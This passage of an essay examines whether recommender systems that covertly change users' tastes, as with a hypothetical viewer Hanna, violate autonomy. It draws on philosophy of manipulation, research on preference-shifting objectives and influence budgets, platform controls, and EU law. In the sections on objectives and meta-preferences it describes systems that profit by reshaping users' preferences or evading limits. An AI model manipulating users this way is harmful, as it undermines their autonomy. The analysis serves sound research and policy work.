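Raz requires only an adequate range of options, so losing one studio's films, or even a whole genre on one app, would rarely matter. Evening entertainment is a small part of most lives, but similarly narrowing someone's possible careers or sources of news would be more serious. Environmental losses could count too. Davradou and Wood (2000) argue in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* that Raz's options condition justifies environmental conservation in general.

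Wall doubts that adequacy is the right standard and would ask instead which range of options is best for a person. On his view, losing an option can matter even if the person still has plenty to choose from. He also denies that more options are always better, because some are so enticing that they draw people away from plans they care about, like the sirens' songs in the *Odyssey*. Adding an endless feed of clips to Hanna's options for the evening might therefore reduce her autonomy by drawing her away from such plans.

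A lasting influence can also improve someone's options, as Chen and Yang's encouragement did for the Beijing students who kept reading foreign news.

### What counts as manipulation

Raz's independence condition rules out manipulation, so it matters what counts as manipulation. In the example, the company planned to change Hanna's taste. More realistically, a company's engineers might keep whichever version of the feed gets the most watch time, without knowing that that version increases watch time by making people like comedy more.

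Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. They acknowledge that it can cost people money but consider the threat to autonomy a deeper harm. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the use of psychological profiles to influence elections.

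By this definition, the planned scheme is manipulation if it works by exploiting one of Hanna's weaknesses. In the unplanned version, nobody is hiding the influence, but it is just as hard for her to notice. Hiddenness is defined by what she can notice, so the influence still seems to count as hidden. It is less clear that a system with no intentions can "target" or "exploit" anything, except in the sense that its training has made it respond to her weaknesses.

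Without the part about weaknesses, the definition would cover too much. A radio station can make listeners fond of a song by playing it often, and few of them notice the influence. The definition also misses some clear cases of manipulation that are not hidden, such as nagging and guilt trips. A companion app that begged its user not to log off would be manipulating her openly. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intention, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and a recommender has no intention to hide.

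In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. On this view, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. More recently he has tried to include nagging and other pressure by arguing that it works when people give in against their own better judgement, so that manipulation always involves inducing a mistake.

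Noggle's account fits a chatbot that persuades people with invented facts, but it fits Hanna less well because loving comedy isn't a mistake. If her new taste is as reasonable as her old one, she can complain only about how the company produced it. Perhaps the app gave her the false impression that all her friends were watching the clips, or kept her up past the bedtime she had set herself. If it did nothing like that, the account gives her little to object to, even though the company deliberately changed what she likes.

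Noggle also requires intention. He defines manipulative acts by what the influencer intentionally does to someone's attitudes, according to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). A recommender without intentions therefore can't manipulate anyone in this sense, though its designers could use it to do so.

Michael Klenk's account makes it easiest to call the recommender manipulative. On his view, someone manipulates a person by influencing her without caring whether the method shows her any reason to do, think or feel what the influencer wants. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators can plan very carefully. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* applies the same approach to recommender systems, whose influence can be non-accidental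 even if nobody intends it.

A recommender trained only on watch time fits this description in both versions of the case. Its training rewards it when Hanna keeps watching, whether the clip is worth her time or she is too tired to stop. But it also fits the description on the evening it shows her exactly the documentary she was hoping for. Someone who accepts Klenk's account could say that this is manipulation too, though of a harmless kind. Knowing that a feed is manipulative would then be little help in judging how bad it is, and we would also need to know what it does to people.

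Hanna can't reasonably blame the ranking model, since it can't have obligations to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation suggests tracing an algorithm's manipulativeness to designers who took too little care to prevent it, which seems the most useful approach here. The engineers in the unplanned version didn't set out to change Hanna, but they could have tested for such effects before releasing the system. If a later test reveals these effects and the engineers leave the feed running, they can no longer claim ignorance.

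### Why it might be wrong without being harmful

These definitions don't explain why manipulation would be wrong when it harms nobody. One common explanation comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that we should not treat people merely as means to our own ends. The philosopher Claudia Mills says a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it produces the behaviour the manipulator wants.

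Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses someone's ability to act on reasons for his own purposes rather than switching it off. This closely fits Hanna's case. She still chooses sensibly every evening, picking what she will enjoy, but the company has arranged for that choice to be the one that earns it the most money. On this view, her approval doesn't answer the objection, because the company's plan relied on it.

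Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Hanna would then need to identify a right that the company infringed, perhaps by lying about how it chose her videos or by using her viewing records without permission. This would make her complaint easier to check. But if the company had done neither, Gibert's critics would say that its conduct was still objectionable, and Gibert would have to either disagree or identify another right it had infringed.

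### When the influence produces its own approval

A change in welfare usually gets bigger the longer it lasts, but a complaint about autonomy need not. If a chatbot tricks someone into supporting a policy, it wrongs her when the trick works, even if she is back to her old opinion the next morning. Evidence that the effects of AI persuasion mostly fade is therefore reassuring about its consequences but doesn't remove the autonomy objection.

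A lasting change creates a different problem, because the person may come to approve of it. Imagine two companies that use the same covert method on Hanna. The first company's influence wears off after three weeks. She goes back to documentaries, learns what happened and complains. The second company's influence is permanent, and when she learns about it she says she is happy with her new taste. If we judged the companies by her later approval, we would conclude that only the first did anything wrong.

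Even so, later approval has some value. People often come to love things they would once have refused to try, and many of them are right to be grateful to whoever pushed them. The value of their approval depends on whether the influence would have produced it whatever the new taste was. If the company could have used the same method to make Hanna a fan of wrestling or cookery shows, and she would have been just as pleased with herself, then we can learn something about the method from her approval but very little about comedy.

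Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to feeds that each promote a different genre. If people approved of their new tastes equally whichever genre they got, their approval would be weak evidence in favour of the change. Their approval would count for more if, for example, the comedy group were happy with their new taste but the wrestling group resented the hours they had spent watching.

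A company could also apply Christman's later test directly, by telling people how its feed had changed them and offering to restore their old recommendations. Some would keep the current ones out of inertia, so the result wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be much better evidence than a satisfaction survey of people who didn't know they had been changed.

Even if the company wronged Hanna, nobody should secretly restore her old taste. That would be a second covert change, this time against her current preferences. Telling her what happened and making the documentaries easy to find again would leave the choice to her.

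### Every taste comes from somewhere

One objection is that Hanna's love of documentaries also had outside causes. Perhaps her father watched them every Sunday. If a taste had to be free of outside influence to be a person's own, nobody would have tastes of their own.

The historical accounts don't require this. Mele considers an imaginary woman, Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can drop. He is unsure whether such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for the first thing she does. Mele concludes that a person needs to lack a certain kind of bad history but doesn't need to have created her own values. A childhood of Sunday documentaries doesn't count against Hanna's autonomy unless something was wrong with it.

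Defenders of feeds sometimes object more narrowly that any ranking will influence people, because some video has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation answers a parallel defence of nudges with an analogy. Everyone on a crowded subway train will bump into someone, but that doesn't entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the company has to put the videos in some order, but it doesn't have to choose the order that will change Hanna's tastes.

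The story works less well against a recommender whose effects nobody planned, which is more like a train operator that packs its carriages to increase revenue. The operator hasn't shoved anyone, but if passengers keep falling out, it is negligent and can't excuse itself by saying that some bumping is inevitable.

These replies still leave open which influences are bad. Hanna's father may have hoped to make her love documentaries, and as a small child she wouldn't have noticed or been able to consent, so hidden influence alone doesn't distinguish him from the company. Klenk's account distinguishes them better, because a father who explains why the penguins huddle together cares whether his daughter can see what is good about the film, while a recommender trained on watch time is rewarded equally whether she can or not.

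### Small wrongs and the value of autonomy

Someone could accept all this and still think harmless manipulation is too trivial to worry about. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen makes a similar case for small manipulations that calm people's insecurities and ease awkward conversations.

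They are right that much manipulation is innocent. But the two people in a courtship know roughly what is going on, and each can manipulate the other, whereas Hanna has no way to influence the company's tastes.

Another case suggests that manipulation can be wrong to some extent even when it helps. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend probably did the right thing. But if an honest conversation would have worked as well, it would have been better, and the reason can't be that the manipulation harmed her. The example doesn't show that the wrong is large. It is probably small when a feed changes one viewer's taste in evening videos, and would be more serious if the feed changed her religion or how she felt about her neighbours.

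Someone who thinks only welfare matters can explain these reactions differently. People who secretly change others usually do it for their own benefit and often cause harm, so we learn to distrust the practice. The distrust persists even when a philosopher stipulates that there is no harm. This explanation is plausible, and inventing more cases won't refute it, because it would explain our reactions to those cases too.

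Philosophers who value autonomy for its own sake can answer in two ways. Wall takes an objective-list view, on which autonomy is one ingredient of welfare. On this view, the original description of Hanna was mistaken. If the scheme reduced her autonomy, she is worse off in one respect, however happy she feels. Others think we must respect a person's autonomy even when doing so doesn't serve her interests. They point out that a doctor must accept a patient's decision to refuse life-saving treatment, even if the treatment would clearly be best for the patient.

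If autonomy is part of welfare, enough extra enjoyment could make up for losing some of it, and a company might defend its scheme by pointing to how much happier its users had become. But if autonomy is something the company has to respect, making Hanna happier doesn't give it permission to carry out the scheme.

### Agreeing to be changed

Hanna herself could give permission. People pay therapists, coaches and language teachers to change them, and some would pay an app to do it. Suppose Omar, who has watched comedy for years, wants to become fond of documentaries. He asks his app to change his taste and agrees not to be told which recommendations are part of the plan. He wouldn't notice individual recommendations influencing him, but he knows about the arrangement and wanted its result. He would have no reason to resist the change if he understood it, so he could pass Christman's 1991 test.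 Mele's condition wouldn't apply to him, because it covers only manipulation without consent.

Accepting terms of service that promise to "personalise your experience" is much weaker consent. Most people would take this to mean that the app will find videos to suit their tastes, and wouldn't expect it to change those tastes. Medical ethicists also widely accept that consent can be invalid if someone obtained it by manipulation, so a company couldn't justify its feed by citing an agreement that it had used the feed to get.

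It is harder to say how much someone can agree to in advance. Wall discusses John Stuart Mill's view of women who freely entered polygamous marriages that left them little freedom afterwards. On one view, these women lived autonomous lives because they had chosen those lives. Wall prefers the view that an autonomous life requires people to keep making their own decisions, so a free choice can lead to a life with little autonomy. He accepts that people can bind themselves, as in ordinary marriages, as long as they keep enough options.

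By that standard, Omar can agree to acquire a taste for documentaries, and probably even one that would be hard to lose. An agreement that also lets the app remove his willingness to reconsider is much harder to defend, because even if he kept a button that ends the programme, he would never want to press it.

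## How designers and lawmakers decide which influence is acceptable

Omar told his app how he wanted his tastes to change. Most people never give such instructions, but their feeds still influence them. A rule against excessive influence therefore needs a baseline to compare people's preferences with.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose we could score how much Hanna values comedy on a scale from 0 to 1. Her score was 0.2 in January and reached 0.7 by June. Without the app, it would have reached 0.3, because a friend started taking her to a comedy club. With a feed that showed everyone the most popular videos, it would have reached 0.6.

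| Baseline | Hanna's score under it in June | Shift that counts against the app |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences in January | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Life without the app | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A feed of popular videos | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If a rule allowed shifts of up to 0.2, the app would pass against the popular feed but fail against the other two baselines.

Hanna's January preferences are the easiest baseline to record, but using them holds the app responsible for the comedy club's influence on her. Such a baseline can also keep people from moving on from their old preferences. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues consider what would happen if Bob already liked conspiracy theories when a system first learned his preferences. A system that served those preferences would keep showing him the theories and steer him back to them if he lost interest. Relearning his preferences from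 time to time might not help, because by then he could sincerely want more.

Life without the system is a fairer baseline because it allows for the ways people change on their own. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences are likely to develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. But a limit based on this definition could restrict language tutors and therapy chatbots, which people use because they want to change. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the baseline is a poor guide when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. It is also hard to observe, since a control group shows only how tastes develop on average, not what a particular person would have come to like.

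A reference system is easier to observe, since a company can give some users a chronological feed. For educational software, *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the reference. But reference systems influence people too, and a company that picks its own can choose one that makes its product look harmless, as the popular feed does for Hanna's app.

None of these baselines separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can tell them apart only by learning what people want their preferences to be. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that brought about this change would cause a large shift by any of the baselines above, but the user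 would welcome it.

Ashton and Franklin also distinguish wanting a different taste from having views about how one's tastes change. A person can be slightly ashamed of enjoying a film without wishing to stop enjoying it. Someone else might want to grow fonder of documentaries, but only by watching good ones, not through a trick. They suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it should ask her first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. A single clip probably changes Hanna too little for such a warning to be useful, but an app could sensibly ask about a plan that would last for months.

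Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could get around their proposal by changing a user's meta-preferences and then changing her tastes with her approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them. A company could prevent this workaround by holding the system to the meta-preferences a user reported before she joined. That would bring back the problem with January's preferences, because she might later have good reasons to want different things for herself.

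### Why simple objectives fail

The table lists Carroll and colleagues' eight rules as objectives that designers might give a system. "Approval" means how well an outcome scores under a particular set of preferences.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | It can gain by making people easier to please |
| Approval by their final preferences | It can gain by winning people over by any means before the end |
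| Approval by their initial preferences | It can lock those preferences in, or serve an ambition that makes the person miserable |
| Approval by the preferences they would have had without it | It can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them |
| Approval at each moment, as long as their preferences develop as they would have without it | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Approval of the next step only | It may still use influence that pays off at once |
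| Approval by one privileged set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still push the person away from it |
| The best result that is no worse than inaction by every preference they could come to have | It may have to do nothing at all |

The difficulty arises whenever the system's best behaviour differs between two sets of preferences that a person could come to have. The designer then has to decide whether to judge the system by her present preferences or by those she might develop. The last rule in the table tries to avoid this choice by permitting only actions that are acceptable under every possible set of preferences. Considering more ways she might change can rule out more actions but never permit more, and doing nothing is always permitted.

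Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues study a simplified setting where a person can have one of two sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. They prove that a sufficiently far-sighted system will have an incentive to change her if she would then give it a higher average reward than it could ever get without changing her. The system loses a limited amount of reward by changing her, but the gain repeats at every step. A system that plans only one step ahead, however, will choose clickbait, which earns a click now but erodes the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

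More fundamentally, the scores leave out information we need to judge the influence. Bob's scores for conspiracy theories are −100 before the change and +100 after it, but the same scores could describe a man who hates the thought of running until a coach turns him into a runner. Most people would object to the first change and welcome the second, but an objective based only on the scores has to treat them alike. Designers therefore have to use a judgement from outside the model to decide which changes are legitimate.

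### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will change people and proposes limits on how far. Let *θ*ₜ be a person's preferences at step *t*. The rule compares her expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline:

Δₜ = *d*(E[*θ*ₜ] with the system, E[*θ*ₜ] with the baseline)

Here E means the average over the ways things might turn out, and *d* is some measure of distance. A system is acceptable only if

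Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

*B* is a total budget for influence, and δ is a limit that applies at each step. Suppose *B* is 2 and δ is 0.3, and we measure Hanna's distance from the baseline once a month under two versions of her app:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual version | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sudden version | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

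Both versions stay within the total budget, but the gradual one exceeds the monthly limit in month 4, while the sudden one passes. The paper introduces δ to control how fast people change, but the formula limits how far they are from the baseline at any time. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much that distance grows each month. With a cap of 0.1 on that growth, the gradual version would pass and the sudden one would fail.

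The total budget restricts lasting changes tightly because it counts the distance again at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 would use up a budget of 2 in 20 months and exceed it in the next, whereas a shift of 0.3 that disappeared after five months would use only 1.5. This suits a rule meant to limit lasting influence, but it also restricts lasting changes that people welcome.

The rule can miss influence because it averages the possible outcomes before comparing them with the baseline. If a feed were equally likely to leave Hanna at 0.1 or at 0.9, her expected score would be 0.5. With a baseline of 0.5, the rule would show no influence, although the feed was certain to change her a great deal. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the influence because it compares the whole range of courses her preferences might take. Measuring each outcome's distance from the baseline before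 averaging would also fix the problem.

The paper leaves others to choose the budget, the limit, the distance measure and the baseline, and nobody can yet measure a person's preferences well enough to apply the rule with confidence. The rule is still useful alongside another of the paper's conditions, that people endorse what happened to them when they look back, because a limit on influence makes it harder for a system to produce that endorsement itself. A third condition is that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences. This condition seems the most practical of the three for chatbots, since much of their influence works through beliefs and researchers can check whether a claim is true.

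### What the platforms' controls do

Platforms have given users more ways to say what they want. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook began to accept plain-language instructions in October 2026. People can add to or remove from the topics the system infers they like, or describe in their own words what they want more or less of. Facebook says the main feed and its short videos respond immediately. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

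Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the Meta system, also used on Facebook, behind Instagram's version of these controls. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests, such as reality TV or painting. The system drops interests with too little support in her history and shows her some of the rest. If she adds or removes an interest, the system stores her edit separately from the interests it inferred, and her edit takes precedence until she changes it.

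In a review, 393 users rated as accurate about 88.5% of the interests they were shown. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without being interested in the subject, and another 29% reflected passing interests. One would expect these mistakes from a system that infers preferences from behaviour.

When someone adds an interest, the system looks for matching videos, raises them in the ranking and reserves a few top positions for them. On average, 79.6% of a user's newly added interests led to a matching video later the same day. In a randomised test, switching off all these steps lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, which suggests that nearly half of new interests would have led to a matching video without them, although the two figures are measured slightly differently. In a separate experiment on removed interests, a stronger filter reduced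 how often they reappeared the same day by 11.8%, so the existing filter had been letting some of them through.

These figures come from Meta and cover what happens within a day, so they don't show whether an instruction still works months later, after thousands of clicks that contradict it.

### When people's behaviour contradicts their instructions

Guo and colleagues found that Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched interests they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A system that ranked only by watch time would therefore tend to show people less of what they had requested, even though they liked those videos more often. The comparison isn't randomised, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways.

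Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using automated TikTok accounts. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could vary the behavior of accounts with identical histories. In their first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts with no interest in cooking.

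The accounts that used "Not Interested" had watched each video before marking it, so their behaviour conflicted with their instructions. TikTok largely followed the instructions.

The effect did not always last once accounts stopped signalling disinterest. After 200 videos of signalling disinterest, some accounts went back to watching the topic, and Kaplan and colleagues compared them with matched accounts that continued to signal disinterest. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned significantly in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It also sometimes returned for accounts that had used "Not Interested", but less often.

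Whether this is a fault depends on the viewer. Someone who returns to cooking videos may want them back, while someone trying to give up betting may have lapsed for one evening. The experiment used bots, so it can't show which case is more common. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a user study of how people give feedback to recommenders, some participants said that platforms did not respond effectively or immediately when they marked something "Not interested".

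Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one related article shouldn't end a month's pause. Meta says it combines users' written instructions with other signals, which leaves users unsure how long a request will last. Instagram also offers a full reset, but it immediately starts learning from behaviour again, so an interest that someone wanted to lose could come back the same way as before.

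Trattner's rule would protect Hanna from her own late-night clicks, but it helps less when two deliberate instructions conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying the new request defeats the purpose of the earlier one, while refusing overrides a decision she is making now. A setting that lets people choose in advance how hard an instruction is to undo could reduce the problem, for instance by delaying a cancellation until the next day.

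Following only people's stated preferences would also have drawbacks. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences of 698 users of a news recommender with what they clicked. The category they clicked most was among their stated preferences in 77% of cases, but those preferences missed much of the variety in what they read. *Compass* (2026) describes a feed that tries to use both stated preferences and behavior. For example, if a user dislikes a video, the feed may suggest a new preference, which she can accept, correct or dismiss.

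All these controls directly affect what people see, but only indirectly affect what they come to want. Hanna can ask for fewer comedy clips, but if she asked not to become any fonder of comedy, a system built around topics would have no obvious way to do that.

### What European law forbids

EU law draws on both the welfare and autonomy views discussed earlier. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

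The company that secretly made Hanna a comedy fan would probably not break this rule. A court might agree that it manipulated her, but she is as happy as before, and liking comedy is not a significant harm. The result would be different for a chatbot that manipulated a user into taking drugs. People who think manipulation is wrong in itself will find the harm requirement too demanding. Those who care only about welfare may wonder why the article doesn't also cover serious harm that a system causes without impairing anyone's decisions.

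The article also uses what the person would otherwise have decided as a baseline. Establishing this is manageable for a single purchase but much harder for a taste that formed over five months, when Hanna would have changed somewhat anyway. The article covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but the words "purposefully manipulative" make it arguable whether a recommender that learned its methods without anyone planning them is included.

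Article 25 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to the autonomy view. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even if no harm results. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts were verified.

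Proving that a badge is misleading is much easier than proving that someone's taste has gradually changed. Article 25 mentions practices such as asking repeatedly for a choice the user has already made and making a service harder to leave than to join, which interfere with a particular decision. Hanna decides freely each evening among the videos she can see, so a regulator would have to argue that changing what she wants also impairs her decisions. Raz would agree, because he thinks manipulation can corrupt how people form preferences, but the article mentions only decisions. It also exempts practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers, so those laws may govern much of the manipulation companies use to sell things.

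The Digital Services Act also gives people information and choices. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend letting minors reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and giving their feedback swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether platforms are meeting their duties to children.

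In November 2026, the Commission was still preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, and its work on the law covers unfair personalisation. Trattner wants new rules to make pauses and removals last, to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to require platforms to explain what will replace it. Regulators could check all of this by watching what a feed shows after a user makes a request.

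Designers and lawmakers would need a different test to find out whether a feed had changed its users. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommender system that isn't based on profiling. That version could serve as the reference system in a randomised experiment with a washout period.
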